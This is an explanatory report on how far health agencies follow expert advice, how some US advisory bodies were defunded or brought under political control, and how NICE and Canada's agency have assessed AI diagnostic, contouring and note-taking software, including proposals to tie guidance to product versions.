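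Dintsios, Worm and colleagues (2019), in *Different interpretation of additional evidence for HTA by the commissioned HTA body*, compared IQWiG's conclusions with those of the Federal Joint Committee, which commissions IQWiG's reports and then decides. They studied the harder cases, in which the committee had asked IQWiG to supplement its first report. The committee can do this when a company submits new data after that report or a hearing raises a new question. It did so in 90 of 229 assessments up to the end of 2017, and the supplements covered 124 groups of patients.

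The committee and IQWiG agreed on whether the drug had any added benefit for 76 of the 124 groups (61%). Both found a benefit in 23 groups, and neither did in 53. Only the committee found one in 29 groups, and only IQWiG did in 19.

Agreement of 61% sounds fair until one asks how often the two would have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two judges, corrects for this:

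kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

IQWiG found a benefit in 34% of the groups and the committee in 42%. At those rates, they would agree about 53% of the time by chance. They actually agreed 61.3% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.613 − 0.526) ÷ (1 − 0.526), or 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

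An earlier study of German decisions used IQWiG's first reports, without singling out the contested cases, and found a kappa of 0.64. Dintsios and colleagues report that IQWiG and the committee agreed much more closely when the committee had not asked for a supplement. The low figure therefore applies to cases where somebody has challenged the advice.

Their analysis also found that the committee was more likely to depart from IQWiG when medical societies or the doctors' own drug commission disagreed with the institute, and when patients had few other treatments. The committee often lowered the high ratings that IQWiG's rules gave for gains in survival. These factors and the cost of the comparator explained a little over a third of the variation. The researchers suggest that insurers on the committee may mark drugs down to prepare for price negotiations, but call this speculative.

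IQWiG and the committee judged the same evidence differently for ticagrelor, which prevents clots after a heart attack. IQWiG first found an indication of a minor added benefit, then withdrew that finding in the supplement. The committee found a hint of a minor benefit.

### Canadian provinces and European rare-disease drugs

Canada's provinces usually follow the national agency's advice, though they don't have to. *Common drug review recommendations for orphan drugs in Canada* cites a study by Allen and colleagues of 174 pairs of medicine and condition that the agency reviewed between 2009 and 2015. Provincial listing decisions matched the advice in 78.9% of cases in Alberta, 81.1% in British Columbia and 78.8% in Ontario.

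Favourable advice carried more weight than unfavourable advice. In Ontario, 93% of the drugs with a positive recommendation later became available, but so did half of those with a negative one. For the 22 rare-disease drugs in the sample, agreement fell to 59.1% in Alberta and 63.6% in Ontario but rose to 86.4% in British Columbia. Only eight of the 22 had the same listing in all three provinces.

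Counts by province also don't show which medicines patients can get across the country. According to *Factors Influencing Delays in Patient Access to New Medicines in Canada*, about 78% of 175 products reviewed by 2015 received positive or conditional advice. By the end of 2016, only 26% of the 175 were listed in every province, and 33% were listed in none. So at least a tenth of the products had favourable advice but no public coverage in any province, though some were probably still in price negotiations.

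Comparisons between countries can be misleading. *Reimbursement Status and Recommendations Related to Orphan Drugs in European Countries* reports perfect agreement between recommendations and reimbursement in Spain (a kappa of 1) and none beyond chance in Germany (−0.03). The German figure doesn't show that payers ignore advice, because German insurers cover nearly every new medicine anyway, and reports from IQWiG, the German assessment body, affect the price instead.

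Pinilla-Dominguez and Pinilla-Dominguez used software to judge whether the conclusions of Spain's official reports were favourable. It rated 87% of the reports on funded products as favourable, and 89% of those on refused products, so the tone of a report did not predict the decision. The two studies probably counted different documents as the recommendation, and in a country with several institutions, that choice can determine the result.

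### Iran and other young programmes

We can measure how often decisions follow advice only where both are on record. *Strengthening and implementing health technology assessment and the decision-making process* (Lessa, Caccavo and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2014–2015 survey of 46 officials and researchers from 30 countries and territories in the Americas. Eighteen knew of no system in their country for monitoring what happened to the recommendations from these assessments. Twenty-seven reported that no law tied decisions to assessments, although 16 of them said the findings were used anyway.

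For such countries, researchers have to ask people what happened. *Impact assessment of Iran's health technology assessment programme* (Yazdizadeh, Mohtasham and Velayati, 2018) followed up all 23 reports that the programme completed between September 2008 and September 2013. Of the 20 lead researchers who answered a questionnaire, seven thought their report had affected the officials who allocate money, three thought it had affected hospitals, doctors or other providers, and two thought it had affected companies.

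Even these modest claims may be overstated. Researchers said that five of their reports had led to policy briefs, but the team found that these briefs were the summaries attached to the reports.

Interviews with seven policy-makers produced firmer evidence. A commission in the health ministry licenses imports of expensive medical equipment, and in six cases it admitted only a limited number of machines because of the reports. Some importers cancelled their plans after hearing the results. A concordance study would have missed those cancellations because there was no decision to compare with the advice.

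Elsewhere the reports often did not reach the people who needed them. One organisation had requested five or six assessments and received none. Insurers answered to a different ministry and had little say in the choice of topics. All 20 reports had appeared in books and on the ministry's website, yet only five of the researchers mentioned this. The average report had a budget of about $1,700. One interviewee said that after an unfavourable result on a drug, an official told the researcher to study its cost-effectiveness again, and the researcher refused. That account is second-hand, but comparing published reports with decisions would not reveal this kind of pressure.

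### Agreement is not influence

The table brings together the main counts, including one more from *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

| Advice and decision | Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA committees and the FDA (Zhang and colleagues) | 2008–2015 | 376 voting meetings | 78% agreement |
| FDA drug committees and the FDA (Daval and colleagues) | 2010–2021 | 298 votes | 88% agreement |
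| FDA committees and the FDA (study of temporary members) | 2017–2021 | 88 meetings | 85.2% agreement |
| IQWiG and the Federal Joint Committee, contested cases (Dintsios and colleagues) | 2011–2017 | 124 patient groups | 61% agreement, kappa 0.18 |
| Canadian agency and three provinces (Allen and colleagues) | 2009–2015 | 174 medicine and condition pairs | 79–81% agreement |
| Iranian reports and funders (Yazdizadeh and colleagues) | 2008–2013 | 20 researchers' replies | 7 reported an effect |

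Easy cases raise these agreement rates. Companies rarely bring a hopeless drug as far as an FDA application, so most applications end in approval. A committee that always voted yes would have matched the FDA's decision on 162 of the 207 new drugs studied by Daval and colleagues, or 78%. The real committees matched it on 88%. Kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.68 for these drugs when calculated from the published counts. That is respectable, but less striking than the 88% figure.

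Advisers and regulators can also agree because they read the same evidence, without either persuading the other. If a large trial shows that a drug halves deaths, the advisers will back it and the regulator will approve it, as it would have done without their advice.

Daval and colleagues list three explanations for the high rate of agreement: the committees convince the FDA, they correctly predict what it was going to do, or the FDA organises the committee to favour the decision it wants. They cannot tell from their data which is right. The third would be feasible, because the study of temporary members found that half of the people voting from 2017 to 2021 were brought in for particular meetings. The FDA sided with the majority of temporary members slightly more often than with the majority of permanent ones (87.5% against 80.7%), but the difference could be due to chance.

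There are hints of the same thing in Germany. IQWiG and the Federal Joint Committee agreed on all the contested neurological drugs, and found that nearly all of them had no added benefit. Dintsios and colleagues wonder whether the committee asked for the supplements only to further justify refusals it already intended.

The decision-maker also usually chooses when to ask for advice. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012, but only 18 a year in 2020 and 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 and 6% in 2021. If an agency consults only when it expects support, it will follow most of the advice it receives.

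Daval and colleagues showed that the FDA rarely reconvened its advisory committees before controversial reversals. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a literature review, cites their work as showing that the agency avoids reconvening them to protect its reputation. That motive is the reviewers' interpretation, and a shortage of time or staff would produce the same pattern.

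Concordance can also understate influence. The 20 drugs that the FDA approved after an unfavourable vote count as disagreements, but the vote may have led some of their makers to run another trial. In six other cases, a committee first opposed a drug and later supported it, and the FDA approved it after the second vote each time. The committee may have led the company to produce better evidence, which would be the most useful kind of influence. Similarly, a Canadian drug plan that lists a drug after negative advice may have used the advice to get a lower price.

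### What would show influence?

To show that advice influenced a decision, a researcher needs to know what the decision-maker would have done without it. The simplest way to find out is to ask beforehand. A payer could record its provisional decision, with its reasons and degree of confidence, and give the record to an outsider before the assessors report. If final decisions then moved towards the advice, and moved further when the advice was surprising, the advice would be a likely cause. But the payer may already have a good idea of what the assessors will say, and it may write its provisional decision with the later comparison in mind.

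A version of this is possible with existing records. FDA staff publish a briefing document shortly before most advisory committee meetings, and it often shows which way they lean. Researchers could find the applications on which the staff and the committee differed and see which side the agency took. Those cases would be far more informative than the many on which everyone agreed from the start.

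Random selection can provide a fairer comparison. An HTA body that has 40 suitable topics and staff for 20 could pick the 20 at random, and researchers could compare what payers did on the topics it assessed and the ones it didn't. A hospital network could send the same report to a random half of its hospitals six months before the rest. Close FDA advisory committee votes allow a rougher comparison, since a drug that wins by one vote is probably much like one that loses by one. But there are few such votes, and the FDA gives less weight to a divided committee.

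None of the studies described above used such a design. Their figures show that open defiance of advisers is uncommon, but not how much the advisers changed decisions.

### Three bodies that depended on Congress

A decision-maker can ignore unwelcome advice. If the advice is public, or if money depends on it, ignoring it may not be enough, and the decision-maker may act against the adviser instead.

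Congress set up the National Center for Health Care Technology in 1978, in part to advise Medicare on which procedures and devices to pay for. The centre made about 75 such recommendations. The American Medical Association opposed it as an intrusion into medical practice, and makers of medical devices saw it as a barrier to sales. In 1981 the Reagan administration wanted no money for it, Congress provided none, and the centre closed after about three years. Its opponents objected to a government office whose opinion could decide whether Medicare paid, and no single report appears to have caused the closure.

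The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) seemed better protected because it advised only Congress, under a board of six senators and six representatives divided equally between the parties, and set out options instead of making recommendations. In the 1980s some of its reports cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. This angered the plan's supporters, but the office survived. It lost its funding in 1995, after Republicans won both houses and promised to cut Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that its studies took too long to be useful in legislation.

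It is hard to say how far the closure was a punishment. The closure came at least seven years after the missile reports, and the office cost about $22 million a year, which made it a convenient symbolic saving. But Congress was the office's only client and its only source of money, so once the majority lost interest, nobody else had to be persuaded. Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it.

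The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research faced something closer to a direct reprisal. In December 1994 it published a guideline on acute low back pain that advised simple painkillers and staying active, and found little reason for early surgery in most patients. Researchers the agency funded had also questioned the evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the back. Spine surgeons attacked the work and lobbied Congress, and a maker of screws for the operation tried unsuccessfully in court to stop the guideline.

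Some House Republicans tried to abolish the agency. It survived with about a fifth less money, and in 1996 it stopped writing guidelines, the kind of document that had offended the surgeons. It went on to commission reviews of evidence that others could turn into guidelines, and in 1999 Congress renamed it the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. In 2025 the health department cut the agency's staff heavily and announced that it would merge what was left into a new office.

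### The preventive services task force

The US Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of volunteer doctors and other experts that grades screening tests and preventive treatments. For most of its existence, doctors could follow or ignore its advice. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 changed that by requiring most private insurers to cover anything with a grade of A or B, at no charge to the patient.

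The task force caused an uproar in November 2009 when it advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties. Congress responded by writing into the 2010 law that insurers should disregard that one recommendation, but it left the panel itself alone.

Businesses that objected to covering drugs that prevent HIV infection challenged the US Preventive Services Task Force in court. They argued that because its members could bind insurers, they were officers of the United States whom the president had to nominate and the Senate had to confirm. In June 2025 the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three in Kennedy v. Braidwood Management. It held that the members were lesser officers whom the health secretary could appoint, because he supervised them and could dismiss them at will and review their recommendations before they took effect.

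Patients kept their free coverage, but the task force lost much of its independence. By statute, its members and recommendations must be independent and, as far as practicable, free from political pressure, but the Court did not read this as protecting members from dismissal. Within two weeks of the ruling, the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had postponed the panel's July meeting. The Court's reasoning is hard to fault on accountability, since somebody answerable to voters should control rules that cost insurers money. But it follows that giving advice legal force can bring the adviser under political control.

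### The vaccine advisers

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members and chose their replacements, as Christensen, Howard and McPhillips (2026) recount in *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*. He had called the old committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although its members had disclosed their interests in detail. The new committee stopped recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns.

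This committee's advice is worth controlling because several federal laws tie private insurance cover, Medicaid, veterans' benefits and a programme of free vaccines for children to its recommendations. The source for these legal ties is *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, from Your Local Epidemiologist, a public health newsletter that welcomed the later court ruling.

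In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for children from 16 to 10, without even the new committee voting on the change. Paediatricians and other medical groups had sued, and the government argued in court that the committee was a "purely advisory entity" and that Kennedy could act without it. On 16 March the judge, Brian Murphy, rejected that argument and suspended the new schedule, the appointment of 13 members and every vote the new committee had taken.

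The ruling had three grounds. Congress had made the committee a required step in setting the schedule, and the CDC had skipped it. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires balanced membership, and only six of the 15 members appeared to have meaningful experience of vaccines. The government also gave no adequate reason for abandoning its established process. Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) explains that insurers and the free vaccine programme continued to cover the earlier list for the time being.

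The committee could not meet after the ruling. It cancelled its March session, and its members gave conflicting accounts of whether the government would dissolve and replace it (Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell, *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, 2026). The lawyer for the paediatricians warned that any new panel would have to meet the same legal standards. By May the administration had appealed (Techdirt, *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling*, 2026). The judge could suspend bad appointments, but he did not reinstate the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed.

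The two rulings differ because they applied different laws. The Supreme Court decided who must be in charge of officials with legal power, while Murphy decided what procedure that person must follow. The act Murphy relied on for balanced membership does not apply to the preventive services task force, so the task force's defenders would find it harder to bring a similar challenge.

### The FDA's committees since 2025

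The FDA kept its drug advisory committees but used them less and followed them less. In 2025 it went against three of seven votes, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two of the three were approvals after an unfavourable vote. With only seven votes, one decision moves the rate by 14 percentage points, so the fall in agreement could be chance. The fall in meetings, from an average of 12 a year in 2021 to 2024 to seven in 2025, is easier to believe. None of the seven took place after July, and in September a senior official said of committees on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed".

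A hiring freeze also left a cancer committee without some of the temporary specialists it would normally have had at its May 2025 meeting, because the agency could not recruit them. After July 2025, the next meeting on a drug was on 30 April 2026. The advisers voted 6 to 3 that day against a breast cancer drug from AstraZeneca and 7 to 1 for a new use of another of its drugs, as McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

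A July 2026 panel on peptides raised a different worry, because the FDA's list of panellists included people who promoted the products, according to Perrone (2026) in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and clinics sell several unapproved ones that Kennedy's followers favour. The panel narrowly recommended broader use of four peptides, despite little evidence that they work or are safe, Fidler (2026) writes in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. If the FDA takes that advice, the next concordance study will count the decision as full agreement, despite the weak evidence behind it.

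The FDA (2026) announced a nationwide effort on 30 September to recruit committee members with a wider range of expertise and views. Whether this strengthens the committees will depend on who chooses among the applicants.

### What left these bodies exposed, and which survived

| Body | What its advice triggered | What an opponent could use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Center for Health Care Technology | Medicare payment, in practice | Annual funding | Closed after about three years |
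| Office of Technology Assessment | Nothing automatic | Annual funding, from its only client | Closed in 1995 |
| Agency for Health Care Policy and Research | Nothing automatic | Annual funding | Smaller budget, no more guidelines |
| Preventive Services Task Force | Free cover from private insurers | Secretary's power to dismiss members and review advice | Continues under closer control |
| Vaccine advisory committee | Insurance cover and free vaccines | Secretary's power of appointment | Members replaced; court suspended most replacements |
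| FDA drug committees | Nothing automatic | Agency's choice of when to meet and whom to invite | Fewer meetings |

The three older bodies were vulnerable because they depended on annual funding. Opponents could stop their work by leaving them out of the budget, without showing that a report was wrong or winning a vote to repeal a law. With the vaccine advisers and the task force, opponents could use control of the membership instead. This gave them more power than cutting funding, because they could replace a dismissed committee with one that gave the advice they preferred under the old name.

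Advice that triggers payment attracts this kind of attention, but OTA made no recommendations, its work triggered no payments, and it still closed. It was vulnerable because very few people outside Congress would lose anything if it disappeared. The vaccine committee, by contrast, was named in laws, and doctors depended on it in their daily work. The judge accepted that paediatricians were harmed because they would have to spend extra time advising families, which gave them the right to sue.

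Other bodies have survived serious disputes. In 1999 NICE advised the British health service against funding zanamivir, an influenza drug, for the coming winter. Its maker, Glaxo Wellcome, protested to the government and hinted that it might leave the country, but the health secretary supported NICE. The outcome depended on political will as much as on NICE's design, since a different minister could have given way.

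Germany's IQWiG had more structural protection, and abolishing it would have required new legislation. In 2010 its board declined to renew the contract of its founding director, Peter Sawicki, whose reports had annoyed drug companies. The official reason was irregular expenses, but his supporters blamed industry and its political allies. The institute kept its levy funding, and a year later it gained the task of assessing nearly all new medicines.

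Congress's treatment of the 2009 mammogram advice is perhaps the most encouraging American example. Legislators overrode one recommendation openly, by passing a law, and the task force continued its work. When an override is public, the adviser loses an argument, but the people who made the decision can be asked to defend it.

There are only a few cases, nearly all from one country where health policy is unusually partisan, and closures are better remembered than bodies that quietly survived. They cannot show how much a levy or a statute protects a body on its own. In each American case, though, the opponents used a power that already existed when the dispute began.

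## How have health assessment bodies handled AI products?

Most of the AI that HTA bodies have assessed is hospital software that does a single job, such as spotting fractures on X-rays. NICE has reviewed several groups of these products through early value assessment, which preceded its early use route for promising products that still lack evidence.

### Chest X-rays

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) examines whether 14 software products that mark suspicious areas on chest X-rays would help to find lung cancer. The population was adults whose GP had sent them for an X-ray, and the comparator was a radiologist or specially trained radiographer reading the image without the software.

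The choice of population made a large difference. Most GP patients who have a chest X-ray don't have cancer, and the aim is usually to rule it out. Hospital inpatients are more likely to have cancer, and to have it at a stage when it is easier to see, so software that does well on their X-rays may do worse on those of GP patients.

NICE's reviewers found no published study that answered the question as set. When they relaxed their criteria, they found six studies of specialists working with the software, on patients from unclear sources, and five that compared the software alone with a specialist alone. Only one of the eleven clearly involved GP patients. All were retrospective, meaning they used images already on file, and some excluded poor-quality X-rays or small nodules. Ten of the 14 products had no evidence.

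Only two studies measured cancer detection itself, both using a product called red dot. One found significantly higher sensitivity (the share of cancers found) with the software. No study showed that the software made reading images quicker. None measured the time to a CT scan or a diagnosis, or how many images the software rejected as unreadable.

The committee concluded that the NHS should use these products only in research. Hospitals that already had them could keep using them under a formal evaluation, with clinicians still reviewing the X-rays. Funding had to come from companies, research grants or other sources outside core NHS budgets.

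In June 2023, three months before the guidance, the government announced a £21 million fund for AI diagnostics, with chest X-rays as one of its priorities. NICE lists the fund as one of the initiatives that should fill the evidence gaps, because the hospitals that won money are to evaluate the software while using it. But ministers were paying to put the software into hospitals just as NICE was advising against its routine use.

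The committee had named one randomised trial as worth waiting for, and its results came out in March 2026. The trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026), tested whether patients are diagnosed sooner if software moves abnormal X-rays to the front of the queue. The software was qXR version 4.0, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. NICE had found no evidence for qXR in 2023.

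The trial covered 93,326 X-rays at five English hospital trusts, and 558 of the patients proved to have lung cancer. When the software set the order, radiologists reported on X-rays in a median of 34 hours instead of 47, according to UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the study. The median time from X-ray to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, which was not a significant difference. The 13 hours saved are only about 1% of a 46-day wait, so they could not have shortened it much. The rest of the time went on telling the patient, booking a CT scan, finding a clinic slot and holding a meeting of specialists. NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, and only 477 scans in the trial met that standard.

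The trial did not test whether the software helps radiologists find more cancers, though there is a hint that it might. In 53 of the 558 patients, the software flagged an X-ray on which the radiologist reported nothing abnormal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found an abnormality. However, the software's findings differed from the radiologists' on 30% of the X-rays, or about 28,000 images. If hospitals gave a CT scan to everyone flagged only by the software, many healthy people could be scanned needlessly.

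NICE removed red dot from its guidance in February 2025 because the product was no longer on sale in the UK. In June 2026 the page's last review date was still February 2025, and the recommendations had not changed.

### Fractures in urgent care

Emergency department staff usually read an X-ray themselves and treat the patient straight away. A radiologist's definitive report may follow days or weeks later. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) examines whether software would help these staff miss fewer fractures.

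NICE's reviewers found 16 studies of four products but none that tested the fifth, qMSK, in this way. The main studies reported these gains in sensitivity (the share of fractures found).

| Product | Who read the X-rays | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency doctors | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency staff | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency staff | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |

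None of these studies found a fall in specificity, the share of people without a fracture whom readers correctly cleared. But most were retrospective, and none took place in British urgent care. Readers generally saw the image without the patient or the case notes. In some studies, researchers used the software's own output to help decide whether a fracture was present, which favours the software.

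The unassisted readers also did worse than the committee's clinical experts would expect in practice. In the BoneView study they missed 39 of every 100 fractures, while published estimates suggest that doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in about 3% to 10% of cases. If staff miss ten fractures in 100, software can help them find at most ten more, so a gain of 13 percentage points would be impossible.

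The cost model had similar gaps. Some companies gave no price, so the assessors assumed £1 per scan. They expressed the result as a net health benefit, which converts the extra cost into QALYs at the threshold and subtracts it from the health gained:

Net health benefit = extra QALYs − (extra cost ÷ £20,000)

A positive figure means the product is worth its cost at £20,000 per QALY. BoneView, RBfracture and TechCare Alert had positive figures, although the margins of error mostly included zero. The model probably understated the value of finding fractures, because it assumed a missed one causes only pain. It also overstated the harm of false alarms by assuming that everyone wrongly diagnosed with a broken hip would have surgery.

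Rayvolve had a negative result because its specificity was 67% to 75% in the study that supplied its figures, compared with 87% for unassisted staff. Its maker, AZmed, objected that the study tested an outdated version of the algorithm. The committee then considered a second study with better results and accepted that Rayvolve could plausibly be cost-effective. The recommendation names the four products but gives no version numbers, so a reader cannot tell which version of Rayvolve the committee meant.

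In January 2025 NICE allowed hospitals to use the four products for two years while the companies collect evidence. Each company must confirm every year that this work is under way and submit the results at the end, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if a company doesn't. Hospitals may use qMSK only in research.

This is a much more favourable result than the chest X-ray tools received. Most of the fracture studies were also retrospective, but they did compare staff with and without the software, which is what NICE had asked about. The risk is also lower, because a radiologist normally checks the X-ray later and can catch a fracture that was missed at first, whereas a cancer missed on a chest X-ray may go unnoticed for months.

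The committee also worried that staff would come to rely on the software and stop looking for other problems. It suggested that they read the image themselves before seeing the AI result. NICE has since renumbered the fracture guidance without changing the recommendations. The two years end around January 2027.

### Planning radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, a professional outlines the tumour and nearby healthy organs on a scan so that the beams hit the tumour and spare the organs. This is called contouring. Several companies sell AI software that drafts the contours for the professional to correct.

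In 2023, NICE reviewed AI products that draw outlines for radiotherapy planning. Its consultation draft recommended nine for use while more evidence was collected, provided that a professional reviewed every outline. The draft allowed three years for collecting that evidence. According to pharmaphorum's *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy planning, says NICE*, NICE wanted to know whether the outlines were clinically acceptable, how much editing they needed, how they affected the radiation dose, whether errors harmed patients, and how much time the products saved. NICE published its final guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning*, in September 2023.

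The main attraction is the time saved, but estimates of it varied widely. The Society of Radiographers' *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy treatment planning* gives costs of £4 to £50 per plan. It also reports NICE's calculation that 75,000 plans would save 3,750 hours if the software saved three minutes on each, but 52,500 hours if it saved 42. On these figures, a hospital could pay anywhere from about £6 (£4 for 42 minutes) to £1,000 (£50 for three minutes) for each hour of staff time saved. NICE could not have known from this range whether a hospital would save money, so it made sense to collect figures while the software was in use, especially with a professional checking each outline.

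### Note-taking software in Canada

AI "scribes" record and transcribe conversations between doctors and patients, then draft clinical notes for the doctor to check and sign. Canada's Drug Agency included them in a 2025 watch list of technologies likely to matter within five years. A watch list describes upcoming technologies without recommending for or against paying for them, so it is an earlier and lighter form of scrutiny than NICE's reviews. Hill, Pulsford and colleagues (2026) summarise the list in *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and Health Technology Assessment*.

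The agency cited evaluations in which doctors spent less time on paperwork, worked less after hours and were more satisfied with their jobs. It also warned that scribes leave things out, make errors and sometimes invent content, so doctors have to read the notes. The useful measure is the time saved after subtracting the time spent checking, because the benefit disappears if checking takes as long as writing.

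Canada's agency also noticed that some clinicians were already using general-purpose AI tools without their employer's approval or any training. Comparing an official AI scribe with notes written entirely without AI may therefore no longer reflect practice in some clinics.

### "Frontier AI" in the report for NICE

Hill and three colleagues, all researchers at the University of Sheffield, wrote their report for NICE's Decision Support Unit, a research team that NICE pays to advise it on methods. The views in it are their own, and NICE "is not bound" to take account of them.

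Hill and colleagues use "frontier AI" to mean products whose effects depend on how a hospital sets them up and which can change in important ways after adoption. In AI policy, the term usually means the most capable models. Their main example is an assistant in an electronic patient record that drafts notes and finds information. Its behaviour depends on which records it can read, what instructions the supplier has given it, whether a clinician must approve its output, and whether it can order a test or a referral by itself. The supplier may alter any of these remotely.

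In health care, such products usually run on a large general-purpose model, so the two meanings overlap. But Hill and colleagues put little weight on the model's power. Their definition would not normally include a locally installed tool that only flags a suspected collapsed lung and has rare, controlled updates. It would probably also exclude the chest X-ray products that NICE reviewed in 2023, because all of them had fixed algorithms that could not adapt to new data in use.

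Hill and colleagues searched for literature on such products and read 37 documents in full. Eighteen were peer-reviewed studies or reviews, two were preprints, and 17 were guidance or policy papers. They found much more writing about how to govern these products than evidence of their effects on patients. Their recommendations therefore rest largely on argument and comparisons with other technologies.

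### Evidence decay

Assessors normally assume that patients will get the same product that was tested in the trial. A tablet in 2030 will contain the same substance as the tablet in the trial. But the supplier of an AI service may replace the model, change the documents it draws on, rewrite its instructions or loosen its safety filters without changing the product's name.

The evidence behind any assessment loses some relevance as treatments, patients and competing products change, which is called evidence decay. Hill and colleagues argue that AI adds another cause, because the product itself changes, often in small steps that nobody announces as a new version. Researchers enrolled the first patients in the lung cancer trial in July 2023 and published in March 2026, 32 months later. A supplier that updated its product every month would have issued more than 30 updates in that time.

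Hill and colleagues think AI products differ from other technologies mainly because they change. They concede that most of the other difficulties are familiar from assessments of screening programmes or reorganised services, where results from one hospital may not carry over to another and usual care may be hard to define. Their case is strongest for services that suppliers update remotely, but the dispute over Rayvolve shows that simpler software can raise the same problem.

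### Tying advice to a version

The remedy is to tie NICE's advice to a particular version, configuration and use of the product, and to state in advance which changes, called review triggers, would reopen the review.

For this to work, assessors need an exact description of what they reviewed. Hill and colleagues would have companies specify the underlying model, the software that coordinates it, the documents and data it can search, its standing instructions, its safety filters, its intended users, its links to other hospital systems, and where a person checks its work. The company would also state what the product must not do. A product that NICE assessed for summarising consultations could not propose treatments under the same recommendation.

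They illustrate the need for triggers with a tool that sorts patients in urgent care. When NICE assesses it, the tool flags high-risk patients, and a clinician decides what to do. Later, a hospital lets the tool book appointments and send low-risk patients elsewhere without a clinician seeing them. The risk to patients is then quite different, even though the tool's name and model have not changed.

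The triggers have to be neither too strict nor too loose. If every small update prompts a review, NICE will be overwhelmed, and companies will have reason to make changes quietly. If almost nothing does, the advice will come to describe a product that no longer exists. Hill and colleagues therefore propose a short list of changes that always prompt a review:

- a new purpose or a new claim about what the product does;
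- a different group of patients or setting;
- a bigger role in care, or more freedom to act without a clinician;
- major new links to other systems;
- changes to the safety measures.

The review would also reopen if there were signs of trouble in use, such as new safety problems, worse results in some groups of patients or an unexpected rise in costs. Most of the listed changes concern how the product is used, which is sensible because a hospital can notice that a tool has started booking appointments much more easily than that a supplier has changed the model.

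Hill and colleagues also propose asking companies for a change plan, modelled on the "predetermined change control plan" that the FDA accepts for AI devices. The company would set out what it expects to change, how it will test each change and what standard the updated product must meet. NICE would use the plan to decide what should trigger a review. It would not approve the plan or take over safety regulation, which is the responsibility of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

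Somebody still has to notice the change and report it. Suppliers don't always know how a hospital has reconfigured their product, and a hospital may not know that the supplier has updated the model. NICE also has a poor record of revisiting old advice. It used to announce review dates for its technology appraisals but rarely carried out the reviews. The yearly confirmation it requires from the fracture companies is a start, but it concerns evidence collection, and a product updated every month could change a dozen times between confirmations.

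### Accuracy, comparators and the clinician

An accurate product can leave patients no better off, as the lung cancer trial showed a month after Hill and colleagues finished their report. It can also add work elsewhere. When software detects more disease, more people need further tests, and clinics that are already full may not be able to see them.

Hill and colleagues want companies that claim their products save time to show how many minutes a clinician saves after checking the output, what the hospital does with those minutes, and how that improves patients' health. Companies would also state the uncertainty at each step. If an assistant saves a doctor five minutes per consultation and the doctor sees more patients, waiting times may fall. If the doctor goes home on time instead, the hospital may keep a doctor who would otherwise have left, but the effect on patients will be much harder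 to show.

It is often unclear what these products should be compared with. Many studies compare one algorithm with another, or with clinicians reading old records, but a hospital needs to know how using the product compares with what its staff do now. If staff already use chatbots informally, the hospital may be choosing between leaving that use to each person's judgment and supervising it. NICE would need to settle on a comparator during scoping.

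Hill and colleagues also recommend that NICE assess the clinician and the software together. Clinicians may trust a confident answer that is wrong, or lose a skill they no longer practise. Two hospitals can buy the same software and get different results because one requires a doctor to check every output and the other checks only a sample. Assessors would therefore examine the training, the display of uncertainty and the rules for overriding the software, and hospitals would record how often staff override it. Assessing clinician and software together matters more as products take on several steps at once. Hill and colleagues describe one system, studied by its developers in 500 online urgent-care consultations, that questions the patient, writes the notes, and proposes diagnoses and treatment before a clinician looks at the case. An omission in the questioning can affect every later step.

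Ongoing costs need attention too. Companies often charge per user or by usage, so the bill grows as staff find new tasks for the product. Hospitals must also pay for monitoring, cybersecurity, retraining and checks on updates, which the licence fee does not cover.

### What NICE could do soon

Hill and colleagues sorted their 12 recommendations by how easily they thought NICE could adopt them.

| Feasibility | Recommendations |
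|---|---|
| High, near-term | Justify the comparator during scoping; count costs over the product's whole life; assess clinician and software together; disclose limits and uncertainty clearly |
| Moderate, after piloting | Tie guidance to a version, configuration and use, with review triggers; check whether evidence applies to the NHS and plan UK data collection; use conditional recommendations; add a short AI checklist |
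| Lower, longer-term | Require a full system specification; require change plans; account for the work of buying, securing and maintaining the product; build a team with the necessary range of expertise |

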